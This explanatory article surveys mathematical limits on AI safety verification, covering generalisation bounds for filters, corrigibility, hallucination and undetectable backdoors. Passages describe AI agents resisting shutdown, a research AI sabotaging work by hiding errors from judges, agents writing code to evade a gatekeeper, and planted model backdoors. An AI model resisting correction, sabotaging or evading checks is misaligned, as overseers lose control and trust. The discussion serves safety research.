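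A time limit makes every rule decidable, since the gatekeeper can run the program for *T* steps and watch what it does. But a program can run the gatekeeper's procedure on itself and then do the opposite of what the verdict implies, which makes the verdict wrong if it arrives well before the limit. A gatekeeper that is right about every program must therefore sometimes take roughly as long as running the program in a sandbox.

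The table's "no" entries depend on three assumptions: programs have unlimited time and memory, the rules concern only visible behaviour, and checkable evidence backs every verdict. A gatekeeper also doesn't need a verdict on every program. It can keep a list that includes every program it must admit and none it must refuse, and leave out other safe programs.

Pérez-Acle also measured how often the problem arises in 2.2 million random programs. About 1.6% of them took the forbidden action. An 8-step test missed 30% of the violations among the longest programs, but a 128-step test missed none among programs of any length. However, every checker that used less than the full time limit was wrong about the program written to defeat it.

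The theorem's practical importance therefore depends on who writes the programs. An AI agent's code is not much like random instructions, and an agent trying to get past the gatekeeper might write programs that are hard to check.

### A checker that can read the system

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) argues that no checker of AI alignment can be sound, complete and fast at once, though any two of these are possible together. Part of the argument rests on Rice's theorem and on the amount of computation needed to verify neural networks. Agarwal concedes that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to deployed language models, which have fixed context windows and finite numerical precision. The rest of the argument is meant to hold however much computing power the checker has. Agarwal reasons that a fast checker can try only finitely many inputs, so it cannot establish anything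 about infinitely many.

The paper's example is a system with one adjustable number, θ. It takes a number *x* from 0 to 1 and outputs 1 if *x* is greater than θ and 0 otherwise. The system counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of inputs, which means θ is at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 is therefore aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but their outputs differ only for inputs between 0.04 and 0.06. A checker that tests only inputs outside this range gets identical outputs from both systems, so it must approve both or reject both.

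That last step assumes that the checker sees only outputs, but Agarwal defines a checker as a procedure that receives the system itself. A checker that reads θ can compare it with 0.05. A checker that sees only outputs can query the system once, at *x* = 0.05, where the system outputs 1 if θ is below 0.05 and 0 otherwise. This query gives the right verdict except when θ is exactly 0.05, in which case the system is aligned but outputs 0.

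Agarwal's own experiment also shows that a checker can prove a claim about infinitely many inputs by calculating from a network's weights. The network had 32 ReLUs and was trained to output at least 0.5 whenever both its inputs are between 0.5 and 1. Interval arithmetic certified boxes covering up to 49% of this region but failed on boxes covering 64% or more. Agarwal presents these failures as the gap that the theorem predicts. They could equally come from the looseness of interval arithmetic, or from inputs for which the output is below 0.5, since the network's accuracy on a test grid was 95%. A complete verifier could show which explanation is right.

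The argument does apply to someone who can only send prompts to a model over the internet. For someone with the weights, the obstacle is the amount of computation required, which better methods or networks designed for checking could reduce. Agarwal's advice holds in both cases. Anyone making a safety claim should state which of soundness, completeness and speed they have given up, what the guarantee covers and what it doesn't.

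### Systems that change themselves

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* replies to Melo and colleagues that a system would have to be safe on any hardware it might run on. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no procedure can decide, for every property, whether it holds in all finite structures. The paper uses these structures to represent all possible finite computers. Like Rice's theorem, Trakhtenbrot's theorem does not rule out proofs in particular cases. Dijkstra's remainder proof, for example, covers whole numbers of every size.

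The paper also models systems that rewrite their own code, representing a rewriting step as a fixed rule that turns each program into its successor. It proves that, for some rules, no procedure can decide for every program whether the successor has the same safety status. The proof requires that the rule turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one and that the rule's effect depend only on what a program does. A program that never answers anything must also count as unsafe and have an unsafe successor.

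The paper concludes from this that even if people know the current version is safe, no algorithm can tell them whether the next version will be. The paper's own example shows that this does not follow. It calls a program "safe" if it answers every input, and its rewriting rule produces a successor that answers no input except possibly 0. No successor is ever safe, so a checker that always predicts "unsafe" is always right. The undecidable question is whether the current program is safe, and the conclusion assumes the answer is already known.

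The paper also argues that only another general AI could adequately supervise a general AI, and that the supervisor would be just as hard to certify. This is plausible if the supervisor has to work out unaided what an arbitrary system will do. But developers could require each new version to come with a proof that it is safe, and a proof checker, such as Lean's kernel, can be far simpler than the system that writes the proofs. The paper lists this option and its drawback, that the system must forgo safe changes it cannot prove safe.

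### Two weaker impossibility arguments

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) starts from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given piece of data. In the 1970s Gregory Chaitin showed that a fixed formal system cannot prove that any particular piece of data has a complexity above a certain limit. If it could, a short program could search through the proofs, find such data and print it, so the data would not be that complex.

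Hasan's theorem is that no fixed formal system can prove that a case both complies with a safety policy and has a complexity above some limit. Hasan concludes that no such system can certify all highly complex cases as compliant, but this doesn't follow, because the part that can't be proved is the complexity. Suppose the policy is a speed limit of 50, and the case is a car's log with a speed of 43 and a million digits of sensor noise. Proving compliance only requires proving that 43 is less than 50, even if nobody can prove that the noise has no short description.

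*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) presents five impossibility results and counts a system as safe only if it causes no catastrophic harm on *any* possible input. One result is that safe systems make up zero volume of the space of possible systems, which Yao compares to an infinitely thin target. That would matter if developers picked systems at random, but people can deliberately write programs of a rare kind. Dijkstra, for example, wrote a program that computes remainders correctly, although such programs are a tiny share of all programs.

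Yao also points out that learning to avoid rare disasters would require many examples of them. This is a serious difficulty, but not the logical contradiction that Yao calls it, because developers can simulate disasters and then test whether the training worked.

### Why most goals favour staying switched on

Some theorems about how agents will behave formalise the idea that power helps with a wide variety of goals, so a wide variety of agents will pursue it (Thorstad, *What power seeking theorems do not show*). *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves a version of this idea for Markov decision processes, which are mathematical models in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects a reward that depends on the state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the highest expected reward.

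Suppose an agent can either switch itself off or enter a room with three doors, each leading to a different final outcome. The four possible outcomes, counting "off", all have different rewards, and only the final outcome counts. There are 24 ways to arrange the rewards, and "off" has the highest in 6 of them. In the other 18, an optimal agent stays on. With 99 doors, it would stay on in 99% of arrangements.

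Turner and colleagues' proof generalises this kind of counting. It uses symmetries in the environment to rearrange the rewards, turning a goal that favours shutdown into one that favours another outcome. If staying on leaves more outcomes within reach, most reward functions favour staying on.

Applying this theorem to trained models is a big step. "Most reward functions" refers to a count of arrangements, but developers don't choose among them at random. They can deliberately choose a reward for switching off on request, even if such rewards are in the minority. The theorem also assumes that the agent can see the full state of its environment and acts optimally, which no large trained model does.

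In his thesis, Turner (2022) still concluded that since most goals conflict with ours, an agent "would very probably resist correction". He has since become much more critical of the optimal-policy paper, mainly because it treats reward as the thing a trained agent aims for. In training, reward strengthens some patterns of behaviour and weakens others, and the finished model need not pursue reward at all. Turner still likes the mathematics, but he now considers optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment and has added disclaimers to the paper.

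Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* drops the assumptions of optimality and full observation. Its theorem needs only a decision procedure that is "retargetable", which roughly means that changing some setting, such as the reward, can redirect it from one outcome to many others. If most of those outcomes require the agent to stay switched on, most settings lead to agents that do so. The result covers, for example, agents that settle for a good enough outcome and some agents that learn by trial and error.

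This is closer to how developers build AI, but it still counts settings that developers may never use. To apply it to language models, someone would have to show that their training is retargetable in this sense and that the settings developers choose are not among the exceptions. Researchers could get some evidence by training models on many rewards and observing how often they resist shutdown.

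### Agents that accept correction

An agent is "corrigible" if it lets people correct it or shut it down. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and colleagues tried to write a utility function (a formula that scores outcomes) for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, and should not prevent people from pressing it or cause them to press it. It should make sure that any new agents it builds behave the same way.

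If shutting down scores less than finishing the task, the agent has a reason to disable the button, and if it scores more, the agent has a reason to get the button pressed. One attempted solution adds a correction to the shutdown score, so that the agent expects the same score whether or not anyone presses the button. The expected score of an action *a* then simplifies to

expected task score if *a* is taken and nobody presses the button

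The probability of a press no longer appears in the formula, so the agent gains nothing merely by changing it. But the agent now plans as if nobody will ever press the button, so it has no reason to use resources to keep the button working or to build the button into new agents.

The formula also creates a perverse incentive. Suppose the task succeeds half the time, and the agent scores 10 for success and 0 for failure, so the expected score is 5. If the agent arranges for someone to press the button whenever the task is about to fail, the remaining cases are all successes and its expected score rises to 10. Soares and colleagues found no proposal that demonstrably met all their requirements.

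In 2025 the computer scientist Aran Nayebi proved that an agent can be corrigible if it has five separate scores in strict order of priority:

1. deferring to people, which includes waiting for approval
2. keeping the off switch working
3. being truthful
4. avoiding actions that are hard to reverse
5. doing the task.

Nayebi proved that the optimal policy is corrigible in a game where a person can switch the agent off and each may know things the other doesn't. The proof requires the gaps between the agent's priorities to be large enough that no gain on the task can make up for a loss on a higher priority. The result does not depend on the person being rational. If the agent makes small errors in learning the scores or in planning, the bound on its probability of failure grows in proportion to them.

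The list contains no rule against killing people. Nayebi argues that the fourth priority rules out killing everyone because doing so would eliminate so many options for recovery. This is reasonable, provided that someone defines the score for reversibility correctly.

A more technical objection is that an agent is never completely certain about its top priority, so it might pursue tiny improvements on that priority forever and never get to the task. Nayebi replies that the top four scores concern only the next action, so the agent does not have to predict the distant future. For instance, waiting for approval always satisfies the first score.

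Nayebi favours a short list partly because of another theorem. If *N* agents, including people, have to agree on *M* separate values to within an error of ε, then in the worst case they must exchange at least on the order of

*M* × *N*² × log(1/ε)

bits of information, however much computing power they have. Nayebi concludes that aligning AI with all human values is intractable. This formula alone does not show that. For two agents, a million values and an error of 1%, it gives about 27 million bits, or roughly three megabytes, ignoring a constant factor. The cost becomes hopeless if the number of values grows with the number of possible situations, and other versions of the bound grow with that number directly. Whether human values are really so fragmented is a question about people.

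The corrigibility guarantee has a similar gap, because it applies to an agent that chooses its actions by these five scores, and training a language model does not automatically produce such an agent. Nayebi regards how well the method would scale to current models as an empirical question. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, though pessimistic, likewise concedes that no universal theorem can settle in advance whether a particular deployed system will ever become unsafe. A valid theorem of either kind is certain, but finding out whether it applies to a particular AI system requires examining that system.

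## What learning theory guarantees about unseen cases

Learning theorists avoid Hume's problem of induction by assuming that new cases come from the same source as the earlier ones. From this assumption they prove generalisation bounds, theorems that limit how far a model's error on new cases can exceed its error on the cases already seen.

### Where the bound comes from

Suppose a developer finishes a filter, then draws *n* examples independently at random from some source and counts the filter's mistakes. A standard inequality guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

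true error ≤ observed error + √(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*)

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the margin on the right is about 1.2 percentage points.

This formula doesn't work for the examples used in training, because the developer used them to choose the model. If a million people each guess 20 coin flips, there is about a 60% chance that at least one of them gets all 20 right, but that person is no better than anyone else at guessing the next flip. A model can likewise fit its training examples by chance, because training chooses from far more than a million candidates.

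The solution is to widen the margin according to how much choice there was. Before seeing any data, someone fixes a code that gives every possible model a name made of bits, with no name forming the start of another. A model whose name has *k* bits then gets a failure probability of δ/2^*k* instead of δ. For any such code, these probabilities add up to at most δ, so the guarantee holds for all the models at once, including whichever one training picks. Replacing δ with δ/2^*k* in the formula gives

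true error ≤ observed error + √((*k* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*)

The developer must choose the code before seeing the training data, because otherwise someone could give the finished model a one-bit name and make the penalty almost disappear. The developer can still use any training method.

With 100 million examples, the margin is about 6 percentage points for a model that takes a million bits to describe. For a model of eight billion bits, or one gigabyte, it is more than 500 points, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 100%. Reducing the larger model's margin to 6 points would take about 800 billion examples.

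Researchers call a bound vacuous if it adds nothing to what people already know. Older bounds give the same margin to every model that a network's weights could represent. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026) reports a proof by Nagarajan and Kolter that such bounds must be vacuous in deep learning, because some of the possible models memorise random noise. The formula above avoids this problem by giving a smaller margin to models with shorter descriptions.

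### Bounds for language models

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) obtained the first useful bounds of this kind for language models in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*. They trained a version of GPT-2 with severe restrictions that made it easy to compress. They then guaranteed that, on new documents, its top guess for the next word-piece would be wrong at most 96.41% of the time, compared with 99.99% for random guessing. The bound for the ordinary version was vacuous, and the compressed version often wrote ungrammatical text.

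That work counted each document as one example, because the words within a document depend on each other. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, found a way to count each word-piece as an example, which raised *n* to 1.2 trillion. For Meta's LLaMA2 models, compressed to about two bits per weight, they proved an error of at most 47.5% for the 7-billion-weight model and 58.26% for the 70-billion-weight model. The larger model has the weaker guarantee because its description is about ten times as long. By the formula above, description length adds roughly 20 percentage points to the larger model's bound and about 6 to the smaller model's.

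Counting word-pieces also narrows the claim to contexts already in the dataset, with only the next word-piece drawn afresh. The bound doesn't cover new contexts, which include almost every conversation with a user.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, proved an upper bound on the average loss of the Pythia models. Loss is higher when a model assigns a lower probability to the actual next word-piece. In a typical case, the loss on the training data is about 2 nats (units based on natural logarithms), and the bound adds a margin of about 1.8. A loss of 2 nats is like choosing among 7 equally likely word-pieces, and 3.8 is like choosing among 45. Guessing from the whole vocabulary would mean choosing among 50,000, so the bound is informative but not tight.

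Shorter descriptions of a model give better bounds. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model was trained instead of compressing its weights. A student model generates possible training texts, and a teacher model picks which ones the student learns from. Anyone who has the student's starting point and a record of the picks can rebuild the finished student. The record takes few bits when the two models nearly agree. It comes to about one bit per weight for models trained with the usual balance of size and data, and this figure falls as the models grow. The resulting bounds were the best so far for language models with about a billion weights.

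These bounds cover the student, not the teacher. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) raises a similar objection to earlier work, whose guarantees applied to compressed versions of the networks. To rely on such a bound, a developer who releases the original must also assume that it performs about as well as the version the bound covers. Testing both on the same fresh examples would be a good way to check this.

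### Tighter bounds for small changes to a model

If a developer starts from an existing model and adjusts it slightly, only the adjustment counts toward *k*. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) used this in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* to bound the accuracy of Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. They trained a strong version by ordinary means, then taught its skills to a copy in which only a few numbers could change. The guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the copy's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the starting model's accuracy.

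Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) applied the idea to safety filters in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*. They adapted five existing filters, with up to 8 billion weights, to new sets of responses labelled safe or unsafe. In the most extreme case, the whole adjustment to an 8-billion-weight filter took 80 bits. Ordinary fine-tuning took at least 800,000 bits on the largest dataset, BeaverTails, and its bounds were vacuous.

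On BeaverTails, which has about 300,000 examples, the compact filters had a guaranteed error rate of at most 17% to 23%, depending on the filter, with 95% confidence. In tests, their error rates were 2 to 7 percentage points higher than those of the ordinary fine-tuned filters. By the formula above, an 80-bit description adds only about 1 point to the guaranteed limit with this many examples, so most of the 17% to 23% comes from the filters' mistakes on the examples themselves, which a better theorem would not remove.

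Both results assume that the starting model was fixed independently of the examples. If its makers had already trained it on BeaverTails, the starting weights would contain some of what it learned from those examples, and the formula doesn't count that. Public datasets often end up in later models' training data, so someone has to check whether the assumption holds.

### When the cases in use are different

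A generalisation bound holds only for the source that supplied the examples. Lamb and colleagues explain that, for a filter that checks a chatbot's answers, the chatbot's weights, settings and standing instructions must stay the same, and so must the mix of user requests. If any of these changes, the developer has to recalculate the guarantee.

A simple calculation shows how much a distribution shift can cost. Suppose a filter has a guaranteed error rate of at most 2%, and then a tenth of its requests start to arrive in a language that was absent from the examples. The filter could be wrong about every one of these, so the new limit is

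0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 100% = 11.8%

The limit is tighter if the shift only changes how common familiar requests are. If no kind of request becomes more than five times as common as before, the error rate is at most five times as high, which is 10% in this example. An attacker can easily break this condition by finding one prompt that fools the filter and sending it a million times, so a prompt that was extremely rare among the examples becomes common.

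The examples must also be independent. A developer might produce 100 million examples by having an AI reword 10,000 originals, but the rewordings add little new information. If *n* is really closer to 10,000, the million-bit model's margin rises from 6 points to nearly 600.

New data can restore the guarantee. Zhu and colleagues point out that if people label examples from the new source that nobody used to choose the model, the description length drops out of the formula, leaving an ordinary test on fresh cases. But someone has to notice the shift first. Comparing recent requests with the original examples will reveal a new language that makes up a tenth of the traffic, but probably not a new kind of attack that makes up a millionth.

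### Low average error can hide the dangerous cases

Suppose one in 1,000 requests to a chatbot asks for help with a serious crime, and a filter is supposed to block those and pass the rest. A filter that passes everything is wrong only 0.1% of the time, so it would meet a guarantee of "at most 1% error" while missing every dangerous request.

The developer could instead collect dangerous requests and bound the error on those alone. This is a better claim, but it rests on far fewer examples. With 800 of them, the simple formula gives a margin of about 19 points even for a filter whose adjustment takes 80 bits. The developer also has to assume that the collected requests resemble the ones real criminals will send.

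Another option is to count each missed dangerous request as 1,000 ordinary mistakes. The loss on one example can then range from 0 to 1,000, and in Qiu and colleagues' version of the bound, the margin grows in proportion to this range. Restoring the original margin would take a million times as many examples. Bounds that account for how much the loss actually varies can give a smaller margin, but the developer still needs to see enough of the rare cases.

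Even a low error rate on dangerous cases isn't enough if a single mistake could be catastrophic. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) notes that nearly all of learning theory assumes that no single mistake is too harmful. Most methods for learning while acting essentially try everything and see what works, which is dangerous when some actions could be fatal. The paper therefore studies systems that can ask for help.

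A low average error can be enough if causing a disaster takes many mistakes. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) considers an AI system that does research for its developers and may be trying to sabotage that research. The system could save its errors for cases where human judges wouldn't catch them. The paper therefore assumes that every error is as harmful as possible, and argues that the system still can't make enough of them to succeed.

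For example, if at most 1% of 10,000 outputs are bad, there are at most 100 bad outputs, too few for sabotage that needs 500. But the 1% limit doesn't rule out sabotage that needs only one leaked password. The argument therefore depends on how much damage each output can do, which people can investigate without trusting the AI. It also requires the error rate to stay low in use, so the sketch proposes to keep training the system during deployment.

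### The loss has to measure the right thing

Most bounds for language models are about predicting text, and a better bound of this kind is not evidence of a safer assistant. A model that predicts an internet forum well will also predict the forum's falsehoods and insults. Lotfi and colleagues found in 2024 that the chat versions of LLaMA2 got worse bounds than the original versions, although Meta had trained the chat versions to be better assistants.

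A filter's loss is closer to what people care about, because it counts disagreements with human safety labels. But in the theorem, the labels define what is correct. If the labellers miss a subtle deception, a filter that also misses it is scored as correct. More examples with the same labelling flaw would only give a more precise estimate of how well the filter imitates the labellers.

*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) is an attempt to formalize this problem. The standard framework, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, has one fixed loss and one fixed source of examples. The paper instead uses a family of imperfect measures, or proxies, each with its own loss, source of examples and acceptable level of loss. The question is how many proxies a system must learn from to do well on the others too.

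A company might, for example, train an assistant on 50 measures of honesty and want a guarantee about the measures it didn't use. This could be valuable, because a system that exploits a loophole in one measure may do badly on another. But if all the measures depend on human judges who can be fooled in the same way, a deceptive assistant could still do well on every one. The paper says that its guarantees depend on how well the family of measures represents the real objective.

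### Why good predictors sometimes state falsehoods

Learning theory can also show that some kinds of error are unavoidable. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves such a result for "hallucinations", or plausible but false statements, about arbitrary facts. These are facts, such as people's birthdays, that nobody could work out from other facts in the training data.

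Suppose the training data contains a million statements of birthdays, and 200,000 of them appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate uses the share of statements that appear exactly once to estimate how often the next statement will be new. Here, about 20% of further statements from the same source would be missing from the training data.

A language model is calibrated, roughly speaking, if the statements to which it gives a certain probability turn up about that often. If about 20% of the birthdays that turn up are ones the model hasn't seen in training, a calibrated model must give about 20% of its probability to unseen birthdays. The training data doesn't show which of these are true, and each person has one birthday and hundreds of possible wrong ones, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements. When the model generates a birthday, it will therefore be wrong about a fifth of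 the time. This happens even if the training data contains no errors, whatever the model's architecture.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why it is reasonable to assume that a base model, one trained only to predict text, is calibrated. If rescaling some of the model's probabilities would reduce its loss, training hasn't yet reached a minimum, so further training should tend to remove the miscalibration. A later stage of training, for example with rewards for good answers, can undo this. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before that stage and less so after it.

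People disagree about whether this makes hallucinations inevitable. In Georgia Tech's *The Mathematics of AI Safety*, published in November 2026, Vempala says they are. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, says they are not, because a model can decline to answer. The theorem is compatible with both views. A model that gives only the birthdays it is sure of and otherwise answers "I don't know" need not state any falsehoods, but it is no longer a calibrated predictor of text in which people state birthdays. The claim "this assistant never states a false birthday" could therefore be true of a finished product, though not of a calibrated base model that has seen many birthdays only once.

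Many tests award one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and 0 by admitting ignorance, so training it to score well teaches it to guess. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is one reason the best models still hallucinate.

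One proposal is to give the model an "open rubric", which explains how its answers will be scored. Suppose a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses three. A model that is right with probability *p* then expects *p* − 3(1 − *p*) points from answering, which is positive only if *p* is above 75%. This calculation shows only which behaviour the scoring rewards, so experiments are needed to find out whether models trained this way become more honest about their uncertainty.

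### Hidden behaviour that no efficient test can find

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone deliberately puts into a model and that appears only on inputs with a secret feature. Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest trainer can give a customer a classifier with a backdoor that no efficient test will find. One version of the result applies when the customer can only run the model. Another, presented as a proof of concept, covers particular training methods and applies even when the customer can read every weight.

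Both versions rest on standard cryptographic assumptions that certain mathematical problems take far too long for any realistic computer to solve. Most cryptographers believe these assumptions, and secure digital signatures depend on similar ones, but nobody has proved them. The result also applies only to observers with realistic amounts of computing power, so it doesn't show that the difference is undetectable in principle.

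A classifier with such a backdoor can still satisfy a generalisation bound. The bound covers inputs drawn at random, which would almost never have the secret feature, but the person who knows the secret can produce such an input at any time. This combines two of the problems above, because the dangerous case barely affects the average and the attacker changes the source of the inputs.

The later paper *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies when people can defend against backdoors if the attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen secret input. If the defender has unlimited computing power, defence is exactly as hard as learning the task from examples. With realistic limits on computing power, defence is sometimes possible where learning is not. But it is impossible for classes of models rich enough to support obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that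 reading it doesn't reveal how it works.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, showed that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. The idea comes from tasks where the answer to any question follows from the answers to random questions. Suppose people know that the correct answer *f*(*x*) is a linear function of *x*, in arithmetic that wraps round like a clock. Then for any *r*,

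*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*)

To get the answer for *x* without giving *x* to the model, the defender picks *r* at random, runs the model on *x* + *r* and on *r*, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each of these two inputs is completely random on its own, so the attacker's secret input almost never reaches the model. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, this procedure gives the right answer at least 98% of the time for *every* *x*, including the ones the attacker chose. Repeating it with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes mistakes rarer.

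This turns a guarantee about average error into one about every input, which the ordinary bounds don't provide. But it works only because the correct answers have a known mathematical structure. Nobody knows of a comparable structure for the question "is this request dangerous?", or how to randomly change a request so that the answer for the new version helps determine the answer for the original.

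For such tasks, a customer may have to rely on evidence about how the trainer made the model. If the trainer publishes the data, the code and the random numbers used in training, someone else can repeat the training and compare the weights. One of the 2022 constructions requires control over only the random numbers, so the customer would also want assurance that the trainer didn't choose them. Retraining a small filter is practical, but retraining one of the largest language models would cost about as much as training it did.

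## What a run of clean tests can show

Developers usually support a safety claim by testing the finished model many times and reporting that nothing went wrong. If the tests are drawn from the same source as real use, simple statistics are enough to calculate how strongly this result supports the claim. That condition is hard to establish for any system, and harder for one that may be able to recognise a test.

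### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on a fraction *p* of cases, and testers draw *n* cases independently at random. The probability that the system passes all of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that remains plausible after a clean run, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

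*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* clean tests, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, because a system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/*n*. If one test fails, the 95% limit rises to about 4.7/*n*.

A run of 3,000 clean tests puts the failure rate below about 1 in 1,000. A company whose assistant leaked nothing in 10,000 tests could claim a leak rate below about 3 in 10,000.

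Even a low limit on the failure rate can allow many failures when a product is widely used. It takes 3 million clean tests to show that a product fails no more than once in a million uses, and at a billion uses a day, that rate would still mean about 1,000 failures every day. Showing a rate below one in a billion takes 3 billion clean tests, and the product could still fail about once a day.

Requiring a clean run also rejects many good systems. A system that fails once in 3,000 cases has a third of the target failure rate of 1 in 1,000, but it has only a 37% chance of passing 3,000 tests in a row. To have a 90% chance, it would have to fail only about once in 28,000 cases. The alternative is to run more tests and allow a few failures.

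Developers can also fool themselves by testing many versions of a model until one passes. Suppose they test 20 versions on 3,000 fresh cases each, and every version fails on average once in 1,000 cases. The chance that at least one version passes every case is about 64%. If they release that version and report only its clean run, they can't claim the usual 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 cases.

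### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

Engineers faced this problem long before chatbots existed. Civil airliners are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met the requirement would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

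*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by Butler and Finelli at NASA, works out how long it would take to test a computer whose chance of failing on a 10-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. A computer that just meets this standard fails about once in 10 billion hours. Seeing one failure would take more than a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

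A possible shortcut is to fix each bug as it appears, plot how the failure rate falls, and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation standard after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of running. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later fix takes longer to reach and improves the program less. They cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

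Littlewood and Strigini also considered someone who starts with no opinion about a program. After seeing it run for 1,000 hours without a failure, this person should give it an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. Anyone who concludes from the same test that the program will probably run for a million hours must already have believed something close to that, because the test adds very little to that confidence.

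Another source of evidence is the record of the people or methods that produced the program. If a method has succeeded in all ten of its past projects, a standard formula gives it an 11/12 chance, or about 92%, of succeeding in the next one. That is encouraging, but it leaves about an 8% chance of failure, far above one in a billion.

Redundancy is another way to try to avoid long tests. If two safety filters each miss one dangerous request in 1,000, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in a million. But a request that gets past one filter is probably hard to detect, so the other is more likely to miss it too. Littlewood and Strigini report that in experiments, combining programs written by separate teams improved reliability, but by much less than independence would imply. Butler and Finelli add that nobody can confirm independence at very low failure rates without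 the same long tests.

Industry has partly accepted these limits. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding category of software but acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Language models are easier to test than flight computers in that a developer can run thousands of copies at once, so 3 million test conversations are practical. Looking back after about 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed that faster computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. They added that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment and the judging of results can be trusted.

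Another program usually has to judge a chatbot's answers. If that program misses a random 10% of leaks, 3 million clean results still put the leak rate below about 1.1 in a million, which is hardly any worse than if it caught every leak. But if it misses every leak in a certain language, more tests in that language won't reveal any of them. If it raises a false alarm once in 10,000 harmless answers, people have to check about 300 alarms before they can call the run clean.

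How much a tester can show depends on the system, the available evidence and the budget. Littlewood and Strigini deny having proposed a fixed limit on the reliability that tests can show, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, though others have credited them with one.

They would also now put more weight on evidence, such as a proof, that a program has no faults at all. If a proof's premises hold, it covers unlimited use, which no run of clean tests can do. In 1993 they thought there were no practical problems for which proofs gave nearly complete assurance. The recent proofs about kernels and libraries suggest there are now some, at least for narrow properties.

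### Driverless cars

Cars are a useful test of these calculations because governments have counted crashes for decades. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles of driving in the United States. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, used the rule of three to ask how far driverless cars would have to go to show that they were no worse:

3 / (1.09 × 10^−8) ≈ 275 million miles

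"Driving to Safety", a 2016 RAND report, estimates that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a single death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's driverless cars had covered about 1.3 million miles at the time.

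Real cars will eventually be involved in deaths, and a stronger claim needs more miles. Kalra and Paddock's estimates, all at 95% confidence, show how much easier it is to learn about injuries, which are about 70 times as common:

| What the miles should show | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, given a perfect record | 275 million | 3.9 million |
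| The true rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Rate 20% below that of human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million |

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles with no human at the wheel. The company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It also reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, or about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58.

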